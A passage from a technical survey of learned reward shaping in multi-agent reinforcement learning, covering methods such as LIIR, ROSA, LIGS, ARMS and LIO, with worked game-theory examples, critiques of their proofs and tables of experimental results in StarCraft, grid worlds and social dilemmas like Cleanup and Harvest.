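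Zeng and colleagues' method also assumes that φ changes the rewards but not the rules of the environment. This assumption fails when other players respond to the shaped behaviour, because φ then changes how the environment reacts to a player's actions. The simple comparison between two copies of the policy is then no longer enough, and Zeng and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Multi-agent methods therefore restrict the problem. LIIR, which is for teams with a common goal, learns a separate extra reward for each member by differentiating through one policy update. In LIO, which is for agents with conflicting interests, each agent learns to reward the others by differentiating through the updates those rewards cause.

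## How are shaping rewards learned for a team with a shared goal?

Difference rewards give each teammate credit for its own contribution, but the designer has to work out what would have happened without that teammate. The methods in this section instead learn a more informative reward from experience. LIIR learns a separate reward for each teammate using gradients, ROSA and LIGS train an additional agent to provide rewards, and ARMS fits a reward to a ranking of past play.

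### A separate reward for each teammate

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, took the gradient through a policy update that LIRPG uses for one agent and applied it to a team. Each agent *i* trains on the team reward *r* plus a learned reward $f_i$ of its own:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \lambda f_i(o_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is what the agent observes, $a_{i,t}$ is its action, and λ is a fixed weight, set to 0.01 in the experiments. For each agent, a separate network called a proxy critic estimates this combined return, and the agent's policy improves according to the estimate. The outer loop then adjusts φ, the parameters of all the learned rewards, to raise the team's return on the task reward alone:

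$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The second objective assigns credit. Suppose a game lasts one move, and the team earns 1 if player 1 shoots, whatever player 2 does. The team's return rises only if player 1 shoots more often, so the outer gradient increases player 1's reward for shooting. Player 2's policy doesn't affect the team's return, so the gradient for player 2's reward is zero on average.

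Du and colleagues tested LIIR in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. The published NeurIPS 2019 reviews list four battles, with three to eight units a side. The reviewers saw clear improvements over the other methods, which included independent learners, agents with a shared critic, and QMIX, which estimates the team's return by combining separate estimates for each agent. They were less impressed by the novelty, because LIIR was close to running LIRPG once per agent. One reviewer noticed that many of the learned reward curves overlapped, although LIIR is meant to encourage different behaviour in different agents. Teammates with similar observations may need similar rewards, but in that case learning a separate reward for each adds little.

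Other researchers later got mixed results with LIIR. In *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), LIIR learned faster than the paper's own method in a battle where the team had only two large units. The paper suggests that individual performance may matter more than cooperation in that battle, which would favour individual rewards. The team in these tests also got frequent feedback, through rewards for damaging and killing enemies. In five harder battles that the developers of LIGS ran, LIIR hardly ever won. The battles and settings differed, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that LIIR's advantage depends heavily on the task.

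*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines individual rewards with human expertise to guide exploration when the team reward is sparse.

### When teammates have to act together

A gradient on the team's return can also point the wrong way. Suppose two agents stand next to an apple that they can only pick up together. The team earns 1 if both try, loses 0.5 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. If the second agent tries with probability *q*, the first agent changes the team's expected reward by

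$$\big(q - 0.5(1-q)\big) - (-0.5\,q) = 2q - 0.5$$

when it tries instead of waiting. Untrained agents with five actions each try about a fifth of the time, so the change is −0.1. An outer loop that follows this gradient would reward both agents for waiting, and they would learn to leave the apple alone. The gradient favours trying only once each agent tries more than a quarter of the time.

To escape this, the agents need a reason to try combinations of actions that don't yet earn a reward. ROSA and LIGS provide one by training an extra agent that earns a bonus when the others do something new.

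### ROSA: a second agent with a switch

ROSA, which Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, developed for a single learner, is the simpler of the two. The learner, called the Controller, acts in the environment. A second agent, the Shaper, has no effect on the environment and only adds to the Controller's reward. At each step:

1. Both agents observe the state, and the Controller acts.
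2. The Shaper decides whether to switch the shaping reward on.
3. If the switch is on, the Shaper picks a number *u*, and the Controller receives the shaping reward in addition to the task reward. Otherwise it receives the task reward alone.
4. An active shaping reward ends at the next state with a fixed probability.

The shaping reward depends on the Shaper's current and previous numbers:

$$F_t = u_t - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,u_{t-1}$$

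This is potential-based shaping divided by γ, except that the Shaper chooses the potentials during play. The theory requires the potential to be zero when the switch goes on and when it goes off, so each period of shaping adds nothing to the Controller's total reward. For example, without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 5 and 0 give the Controller shaping rewards of 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero.

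The Shaper's own reward on each step is

$$r_t + I_t F_t - c_t + L(s_t)$$

where $I_t$ is 1 while the switch is on and 0 otherwise, $c_t$ is a cost for switching on, and *L* is a bonus for reaching a rarely visited state. In most of the experiments, the bonus came from a network trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the prediction error measures novelty. The cost is supposed to keep the Shaper from adding rewards where they make little difference.

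### What the proofs cover

Mguni and colleagues claim that the Shaper does not change the Controller's optimal policies, that the Shaper's best policy maximises the task return, and that after some point in training the Controller does at least as well as it would have done alone. They assume, among other things, a stationary environment, a finite number of switches, and a novelty bonus that disappears after enough visits. Their proof that learning converges covers value estimates that are linear in fixed features of the state, but their experiments used deep neural networks.

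The first claim follows from the cancellation. The others are harder to accept. If the Controller's policy is fixed, the Shaper can't change which states the Controller visits. The shaping rewards add up to zero and switching on has a cost, so the Shaper's best policy is never to switch on. Shaping helps because the Controller *learns* from it, but that benefit arrives in later episodes, which the Shaper's return doesn't include. The proof of the second claim avoids the problem by treating the total switching cost as a constant, so the cost can't influence where the Shaper adds rewards.

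The published program also differs from the formula. Its pseudocode adds the difference between two of the Shaper's numbers at every step when the switch is on, without setting the first and last numbers to zero. The appendix lists a discount factor of 0.95 for the shaping reward and 0.99 for the Controller's task return, and the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1. That limit alone would turn the rewards 3, 2 and −5, which sum to 0, into 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. The experiments therefore tested a method without the guarantee, and the Shaper may have learned partly by collecting shaping rewards that did not cancel.

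Even so, ROSA did well in three mazes. In one, which had an easy goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Shaper learned to add rewards along the path to the harder goal. In another, the agent had to pass through a gateway between two rooms. ROSA added rewards for reaching the gateway and was the only method tested that learned to reach the goal. The third maze had a large unexplored area with no task reward. Agents with an ordinary novelty bonus wasted time there, but ROSA learned to ignore the area.

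On larger tasks, ROSA clearly beat the other methods in a cartpole task with sparse rewards and in the Atari game Gravitar, and roughly matched the best of them in Solaris and Super Mario. The other methods included LIRPG on all four tasks, and BiPaRS on cartpole, where a hand-written shaping reward was available.

The switch also helped. In the maze with two goals, a Shaper that had to add rewards in every state needed almost 50,000 more steps to bring the average return to 0.5. But ROSA worked well only when the switching cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1, and Mguni and colleagues say that this setting needs tuning for each environment. They also searched over the weights of both rewards, the probability that shaping ends, and the size of the novelty network. The values they list allow 480 combinations, so a designer who uses ROSA has to search over settings instead of writing a shaping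 reward.

### LIGS: one Generator for the whole team

*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used the same scheme for a team. Its additional agent, the Generator, observes the state and all the agents' actions. Its novelty bonus is for unfamiliar *combinations* of a state and everyone's actions, which directly addresses the problem with the apple. In the experiments, the Generator had only one number it could choose, so it learned only where to switch the reward on. Under the formula, the agents then receive a reward of about 1 early in a period of shaping and lose about 1 at the end.

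Mguni and colleagues compared LIGS with several methods in a grid world where agents collect apples. The main comparison was with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent acts on its own observations but a shared critic uses information about all the agents during training. LIGS also trained its team with MAPPO, so the difference in their results shows what the Generator added.

LIGS did best in the first test, where all the agents had to collect an apple at the same moment and the team lost reward if only some of them tried. With two agents, its Generator switched on the shaping reward only when both were within two cells of the apple, so it rewarded them for arriving together. In the second test, agents could settle for a small, easy reward in one part of the grid or coordinate for a larger total in another. MAPPO needed around 400,000 episodes to match the rewards that LIGS reached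 quickly.

The third test had the sparsest reward, which was 1 for reaching an apple before an opposing team with a fixed policy and 0 otherwise. LIGS and MAPPO did well, so the Generator evidently wasn't necessary for this task. The remaining methods, including LIIR, learned nothing.

LIGS also had the highest win rates in all five StarCraft battles. In one of them, MAPPO needed more than a million extra steps to catch up. However, Mguni and colleagues ran each method only three times per battle and reported the median, so luck could easily explain the smaller differences.

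In a team, a stable point in the theory may not solve the task. Mguni and colleagues define a stable point as an equilibrium among the agents and the Generator, and they state that the agents' policies at such a point solve the team's task. But suppose two agents each earn 10 if both choose *a*, 5 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If both choose *b* and the Generator never switches on, no agent can gain by changing alone, and switching on would only add a cost for the Generator. This point is stable but gives half the best possible return. The Generator may well help a team avoid such outcomes, as the second test suggests, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

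### Learning a reward from rankings

ARMS, by Abboud and Gal, learns by comparing trajectories, which are the sequences of situations and actions in all or part of an episode. It builds on SORS, a single-agent method that Memarian, Goo and colleagues developed for simulated robots (*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021). A sparse reward gives little information about individual steps, but it can still show which of two trajectories was better. A network can then learn to reward individual steps so that their totals put the trajectories in the same order.

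Both methods alternate between two phases:

1. In the *reinforcement learning phase*, the agents train on the learned reward for a while, and the program saves their trajectories along with the task rewards they earned.
2. In the *reward-learning phase*, the program draws pairs of saved trajectories and adjusts the reward network so that the trajectory with the higher task return also gets the higher learned return.

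Suppose trajectory A has a higher task return than trajectory B. If *f*(A) and *f*(B) are their discounted totals of learned reward, the network's estimate of the probability that A is better is

$$P(\text{A better than B}) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)}+e^{f(B)}}$$

and the loss for the pair is −log *P*. (Abboud and Gal's equations, taken literally, would train the network to rank the pair in reverse, presumably because of a slip in the notation.) For example, if the learned totals are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, then *P* = 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. The update raises A's total and lowers B's. Once the totals are 0.6 and 0.2, *P* is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. It makes no difference to the loss whether A was slightly better than B or a hundred times better, because the network learns only from the order.

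Unlike the gradient methods, ARMS doesn't estimate how a change in the reward would affect the trained policies. This makes it simpler to compute, but nothing in the loss favours rewards that are easy to learn from. The learned reward also replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, so the task reward affects the agents only through the ranking.

Memarian and colleagues found that SORS learned much faster than the same algorithm with the sparse reward on several robot movement tasks, and sometimes about as fast as that algorithm with a hand-designed dense reward. SORS still needs some successes to rank, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that it could fail when rewards are so rare that an agent never obtains one. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a milder version of this problem by also learning from trajectories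 without a task reward.

According to Abboud and Gal, a 2025 method by Bui, Mai and Nguyen also applies rankings to teams. It turns the outcomes of whole episodes into preferences between trajectories and learns an implicit reward from them, within a system that divides the team's expected return among the agents. ARMS instead ranks each agent's part of a trajectory by that agent's own reward.

### Pathfinding with delayed rewards

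Abboud and Gal tested ARMS with 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, where obstacles blocked 30% of the cells. Each agent had to reach a target without colliding with the others, and then received a new target. Each agent saw an 11 × 11 area around itself, in which a route planner had marked the way to the target. The agents shared one policy network and one reward network, so the reward network could learn from every agent's experience.

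The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto a marked cell. To make it sparser, Abboud and Gal saved up the reward and paid it out every 10, 20 or 30 steps. They compared ARMS with no shaping and with potential-based shaping that used the distance to the target in rows and columns. These are the total original rewards at the end of training for agents that used independent PPO, in which each agent's critic sees only that agent's observations:

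| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

The advantage of ARMS over no shaping grew with the delay between rewards, from 39% more reward at a delay of 10 steps to more than twice as much at 30. ARMS had no advantage when Abboud and Gal gave the original reward at every step, as one would expect, since the agents then already had the detailed feedback that ARMS is meant to reconstruct. With MAPPO, the advantage was clearest for 16 and 32 agents, and MAPPO without shaping came fairly close at a delay of 10 steps.

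Surprisingly, ARMS worked at the longer delays even though the network compared segments of only 16 steps. If segments start at random points, a fifth of them contain no reward when rewards arrive every 20 steps, and nearly half contain none when they arrive every 30. A segment may also begin just before a reward arrives and be credited with reward earned in earlier steps. With enough pairs of segments, these errors apparently averaged out.

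The comparison with potential-based shaping is less informative than it looks because it used distance in rows and columns as the potential. On a map full of obstacles, that distance can reward an agent for moving into a dead end. The remaining length of the planner's route would have been a better potential, and the planner had already found that route. The reward was also sparse mainly in time. Even a randomly moving agent steps onto a marked cell fairly often, so there was nearly always something to rank.

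### Agents that stepped back and forth

ARMS agents in these runs collected far more reward than the others but almost never reached their targets, which the totals in the table don't show. Many had learned to step back and forth. Each step onto a marked cell earned a small reward and the step back earned nothing, so an agent could collect a reward on every other step without getting closer to its target.

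Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop between the policies and the learned reward. Early in training, agents often collide or block each other, so their trajectories cover only a few kinds of situation. The reward network trains on these trajectories and learns little about the value of other behaviour. The agents then adapt to that reward, which makes their trajectories even more alike. Because the agents share one policy network, bad behaviour also spreads to all of them at once.

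More exploration helped. PPO has a setting that controls how much the agents vary their actions, and Abboud and Gal raised it from 0.023, the value behind the table above, to 0.35. They measured throughput, the number of targets reached per time step by all agents together. Multiplied by the 256 steps of an episode, their averages come to:

| Algorithm with ARMS | Agents | Targets reached, low exploration | Targets reached, high exploration |
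|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Independent PPO | 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Independent PPO | 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |
| MAPPO | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MAPPO | 16 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 1.3 | 29.7 |

With high exploration, the agents reached many more targets in most cases, but at best only about one per agent in an episode. Eight agents with MAPPO barely improved. Results varied widely, and for 16 agents with independent PPO, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

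With more exploration, the agents sometimes earned less reward by the end of training, even though they reached more targets. The original reward was therefore a poor measure of success. It gave credit for steps along the route but not for arriving, so it could rank a trajectory in which an agent stepped back and forth above one in which it got stuck behind others on its way to the target, and ARMS reproduced that ranking.

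Abboud and Gal then took agents trained with high exploration and tested them on 50 new maps. ARMS agents generally collected reward faster than the others and collided less. With 32 agents and independent PPO, ARMS had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for potential-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. This suggests that the learned reward led agents to keep out of each other's way. In one example, the reward turned negative when an agent passed next to another. But the throughput table covers only ARMS, so it doesn't show whether the other agents reached more or fewer targets. That comparison matters most because ARMS agents had collected reward without reaching their targets.

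### Does the same ranking mean the same equilibria?

Abboud and Gal's equilibrium theorem assumes that the learned reward ranks each agent's trajectories exactly as the original reward does. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same actions in the same state always lead to the same result. Under these assumptions, each agent chooses between fixed trajectories, and its best trajectory stays the best under any reward change that preserves their ranking.

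This argument fails when outcomes are random, because a learned reward can keep the order of the outcomes and still change which move is best. Suppose a safe move always earns 1, while a risky one earns 2 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing. The safe move is better, since the risky one earns only 0.8 on average. If the learned reward replaces the 2 with 10 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, the order is the same, but the risky move now earns 4 on average and becomes the better choice.

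Other agents' policies may be random, so outcomes can be random even in a deterministic environment. Abboud and Gal overlook this in their proof when they fix the other agents' policies and treat what remains as deterministic, which is correct only if those policies never randomise. The following game, which is not from their paper, shows what can go wrong.

A shooter aims left or right, and a keeper guards one side. The shooter earns 2 for scoring on the left, 1 for scoring on the right, and 0 if the keeper guards the side it aims at. The keeper earns 1 for guarding that side and 0 otherwise. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one of the players would always gain by switching. The same is true of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

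In the mixed equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either side. If the keeper guards the left with probability *g*, the shooter expects 2(1 − *g*) from aiming left and *g* from aiming right. These are equal at *g* = 2/3. The shooter must aim left half the time to keep the keeper indifferent.

Now let the learned reward change the shooter's values from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 and leave the keeper's alone. Every outcome keeps its rank for both players, so the theorem would predict the same equilibrium. But the shooter is now indifferent when 10(1 − *g*) = *g*, which gives *g* = 10/11:

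| | Original reward | Learned reward with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter's values | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 10 |
| Shooter aims left | 50% | 50% |
| Keeper guards left | 67% | 91% |

The new policies are not an equilibrium of the original game. Against a keeper that guards the left 91% of the time, the shooter's original reward averages 0.18 for aiming left and 0.91 for aiming right, so the shooter should always aim right. Potential-based shaping would not have changed the game's equilibria.

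The theorem holds for equilibria in which no agent randomises, provided that the environment is deterministic and the ranking is exact. In practice, the ranking won't be exact, because the network in ARMS learns from a sample of short segments and takes only one agent's current observation and action as input, so it can't distinguish situations that look the same but may have different histories. Raising the exploration setting reduced the stepping back and forth, but it also makes every policy more random, which takes the agents further from the theorem's conditions.

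Agents may learn very differently from two rewards that rank everything identically. Abboud and Gal found that dividing the learned reward by ten, which can't change any ranking, greatly improved performance. This may be because the exploration setting has more influence when rewards are smaller.

For a team with one shared reward in a deterministic environment, a learned reward that keeps the order of the outcomes has the same best joint outcome. Changing the sizes of the rewards can help the team find that outcome. In the apple example, the outcomes are worth −0.5, 0 and 1, and untrained agents learn to wait. If a learned reward raised the 1 to 5, trying would change the expected team reward by 6*q* − 0.5 instead of 2*q* − 0.5. At *q* = 0.2 this is +0.7, so both agents would learn to pick up the apple. But the ranking loss has no term that favours the larger value, because it does not measure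 how the agents will respond to the reward.

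## What happens when the agents' interests conflict?

Teammates with a shared reward all want the same outcome. In many other games each agent has its own reward, and an agent can earn more at the others' expense. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating earns the *other* player 3. The table gives player 1's reward first:

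| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and receive 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had cooperated. Game theorists call such a conflict between individual and common interest a social dilemma.

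In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, so it can't make mutual cooperation one. To do that, the shaping reward has to change the game so that cooperating becomes a best response.

### Sharing enough to make cooperation pay

One way to change the game is for the players to share their rewards. In the scheme of Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, each player agrees in advance to keep a fraction *s* of its reward and give the rest to the other. If both keep 70%, a player who defects against a cooperator keeps 2.8 of its 4 and hands over 1.2:

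| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (3 instead of 2.8) and a defector (1.2 instead of 1). For any *s*, a player gains *s* by defecting and 3(1 − *s*) by cooperating, its share of the 3 that the other player receives. Cooperating is therefore better whenever *s* is below 3/4. OpenAI Five's team spirit shares rewards in the same way, and τ = 0.6 would produce this table.

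With more than two players, it matters who shares with whom. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and a player who cooperates loses 1 while the next player gains 3. If each player splits what it gives away equally between the other two, a player gains by cooperating only when everyone keeps less than 60% of their own reward. If each shares only with the previous player, whose cooperation benefits it, the threshold rises to 75%. A method that learns a separate sharing rate for each recipient could take advantage of this.

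### The river and the orchard

Most experiments use two grid games in which the dilemma develops over many steps. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would rather pick apples while someone else cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few other apples remain nearby, and never in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch keeps the whole reward, but all the agents lose the apples that would have grown there.

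Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing these games require. They trained seven selfish agents, then lowered in steps the fraction of its reward that each agent kept. In Harvest, the group's total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, the total was highest when agents kept 25%. One agent there cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned.

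In further runs, agents that shared this much also did better than agents that split everything equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily tell what its own actions achieve if it keeps more of its own reward. But the thresholds depend on how well the agents learned to cooperate, and in Harvest they did not learn to do so very well. All seven together collected less than a single agent did alone on the map.

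### Evolving a concern for others

A designer can tune the amount of sharing by hand or use an evolutionary algorithm to find it. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used population-based training (PBT) with 50 agents, five of which played in each match. Evolution adjusted the weights of a small neural network that produced an extra reward for each agent. The network's inputs were running totals of every player's recent task rewards, so it could, for example, reward an agent when others ate apples.

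Wang and colleagues varied how the program chose players for a match and whether the players had separate reward networks:

| Reward network | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similar cooperativeness | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Similar cooperativeness | High in both games |
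| One shared by all five | Random | High in both games |

Separate networks fail under random matching because selection works against generous agents. If a network rewards its agent for other players' apples, the agent spends more time cleaning. The other four eat the apples and achieve higher task returns, so evolution favours their networks over the cleaner's.

Matching cooperative agents with each other removes this disadvantage, because a cleaner then benefits from other cleaners. But the program has to identify which agents are cooperative. In Cleanup it counted each agent's cleaning steps, and in Harvest it picked out agents that earned less than average. Such signals may be unavailable or easy to fake outside a simulator.

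In the last arrangement, the reward networks formed a separate population. For each match, the program picked one network, gave it to all five players and scored it by their total task return, while the policies still competed on their individual returns. A network that encouraged cleaning now got credit for all the apples that grew as a result, and no player had a more selfish network than the others. These agents did about as well as agents with inequity aversion, a hand-designed reward that penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others.

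This arrangement changed two things at once, since the players shared a network and evolution selected it by the group's return. Wang and colleagues didn't test separate networks selected by the group's return, so it isn't clear that sharing a network was necessary. When the networks received each player's *expected* future reward instead of its recent reward, training was less stable and usually less successful, probably because the agents first had to learn to make good predictions.

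### LIO: learning to pay others

Evolution needs someone to run the population and score the group. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let selfish agents change each other's rewards instead. Each agent in their method, LIO, has an ordinary policy and a payment function. The payment function is a neural network that observes the situation and the other agents' actions, and then gives each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats three steps:

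1. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy on its task reward plus the payments it received.
2. They play a second episode with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its payment function to raise its own task return in the second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

For the third step, the agent has to know how its payments changed the others' policies. If η are the parameters of agent *i*'s payment function and θ′ⱼ is agent *j*'s policy after the update, then, leaving out the cost of payments,

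$$\nabla_{\eta} J_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \nabla_{\eta}\theta'_j \;\nabla_{\theta'_j} J_i$$

The gradient in LIO has two factors, the effect of agent *i*'s payments on agent *j*'s policy and the effect of that policy on agent *i*'s task return. LIRPG and similar methods leave out the other agents' reactions to a shaping reward, whereas LIO's gradient comes entirely from these reactions. They appear after a single update because the payments enter the other agents' rewards directly.

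Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, so agent 2 becomes more likely to cooperate once agent 1 rewards it over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1, whatever agent 1 does. The gradient therefore always pushes agent 1 to increase the reward it gives for cooperation and reduce the reward it gives for defection.

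The proof treats payments as free. Agent 1 would still gain if it had to fund a payment of slightly over 1, since it gets 2 in return, but the proof doesn't show that agents would learn to pay under those conditions.

### Levers, apples and almost free money

In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only while enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever. Without rewards from one another, selfish agents either stayed put or all went for the door, and their total reward was negative. LIO agents came close to the best possible totals. These are 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull the lever (10 − 1), and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull it (10 − 2).

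Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary agents an extra action for paying others. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode.

In a small version of Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent learned to clean, and the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected much more reward than ordinary agents or agents with inequity aversion, and nearly as much as agents under central control. To see which actions the apple-picker rewarded, Yang and colleagues paired it with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave more reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Late in training it also rewarded misses,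 perhaps because its real partner no longer missed, so training no longer reinforced the distinction.

Agents in these experiments give up almost nothing when they offer incentives to others. As *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out, the incentives an agent gives are not subtracted from its own reward. They count only in a separate cost term, which Yang and colleagues multiplied by 0.0001 in Cleanup. When they set the multiplier too high, the incentives shrank to zero before the agents could learn what effect they had. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can learn *what* to reward, but weak evidence that they would give up their own reward to do it.

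LIO is also sensitive to the size of the rewards. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the rewards during training, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. LIO agents then cooperated less in three of four games. A cap on the incentives agents can give each other could in principle be enough to cause this. If the gain from defecting grows from 1 to 5, a maximum incentive of 3 can no longer outweigh it.

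DRIVE replaces learned payments with a fixed rule. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. They reply with the difference between their own average reward and the reported one, and both sides adjust their rewards by that difference. In the first table of this section, when a defector gets 4 and a cooperator gets 0, the rule would swap the two rewards. Cooperating would then earn 3 against a cooperator, where defecting would earn 0, and 4 against a defector, where defecting would earn 1. The swap works at any reward scale, and DRIVE agents kept cooperating through most of the reward changes, though cooperation dipped briefly when rewards came close to zero. But the rule reacts to any gap in rewards, including one that comes from skill or luck.

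### Learning how much to share

*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) gives each agent a second policy that sets how it shares its reward. The paper tests this in Cleanup with six agents in three teams of two. Every 96 episodes, the second policy chooses what fractions of the agent's reward to keep, put into its team's pool and put into a pool for all six agents. Each agent's share of a pool is proportional to the fraction of its reward that it contributed, not the amount.

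This rule favours cleaners. Suppose a cleaner earns nothing and puts its whole reward into a pool, while an apple-picker earns 10 and puts in half. The pool then contains 5. The cleaner put in twice as large a fraction of its reward as the apple-picker did, so it receives 3.33 and the apple-picker receives 1.67. The apple-picker ends up with 6.67. It could keep all 10 by leaving the pool, but the cleaner would then earn nothing and might stop cleaning.

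The agents started by sharing all their reward with everyone. By adjusting their settings, they earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents that shared everything within their teams, without adjustments, earned slightly more than that but divided it less equally. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned settings fixed from the start. These agents earned the most, slightly more than the team-sharing agents, and divided it much more equally. The learned settings were therefore useful, but adjusting them during training seems to have reduced what the agents earned.

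### Whose return should the outer loop raise?

The outer loop's objective is obvious when a team shares one reward, but someone has to choose it when the agents' interests conflict. Wang and colleagues selected reward networks based on the group's total reward. LIO agents adjust the rewards they give other agents to raise their own task return, and Tilbury and Radke's agents adjust how they share rewards to raise their own reward after sharing.

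Total reward is a simple measure, and it can justify a role that lowers an agent's own reward, such as cleaning. However, it does not show how the reward is divided. In the two-player Escape Room, the best total is 9, but before incentives are counted, one agent has 10 and the other has −1. Adding rewards also assumes that they are comparable. If a designer multiplied one agent's rewards by ten, its interests would count ten times as much in the total, although its own best policy would not change.

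Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that the settings with the highest total return often left one agent with almost nothing. They therefore also chose settings by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns. Returns of 10 and 0 have a higher total than returns of 5 and 4, but their product is 0 rather than 20. In one version, each agent also kept a record of who had come out ahead in earlier episodes and gave less weight to its own gains when it was ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then took turns in the role that reduces an agent's own return. Taking turns makes returns more equal without lowering the total.

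Equality and total reward can also improve together. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines a hand-designed reward for others' success with one for equality, and reports higher totals and more equal returns than with inequity aversion alone. But aiming for equality or to protect the worst-off can change which actions count as cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector, rather than also defecting, raises the total from 2 to 4 but lowers the smaller reward from 1 to 0. Willis and colleagues note that the game no longer meets their definition of a social dilemma if the aim is to help the worst-off player.

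If each agent pursues its own return, no one has to agree on a common measure, and independent owners might accept this arrangement more readily. LIO's results show that it can produce a high total return, but nothing in the objective protects the other agents.

### When the payments stop

Learned incentives might be needed only during training, like most other shaping rewards. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested this with a separate planning agent that rewarded and punished two players. The planner looked one learning step ahead, as LIO does, but aimed to raise the players' total reward. After 4,000 rounds, they switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000.

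They used three games, all with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The games differ in what happens when one player exploits the other. The last three columns give the probability that both players cooperate:

| Game | Exploiter and exploited receive | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 and 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
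| Chicken | 3.5 and 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 and 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation outlasted the incentives only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. In that game, a player does better by cooperating if the other player cooperates more than half the time. These players started at 25%, so the planner only had to raise their cooperation rate above half. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, so defection returned as soon as the incentives ended. Results for Chicken varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show.

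In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let selfish agents give away some of their reward in games like Stag Hunt. With this option, the agents reached the better equilibrium more often.

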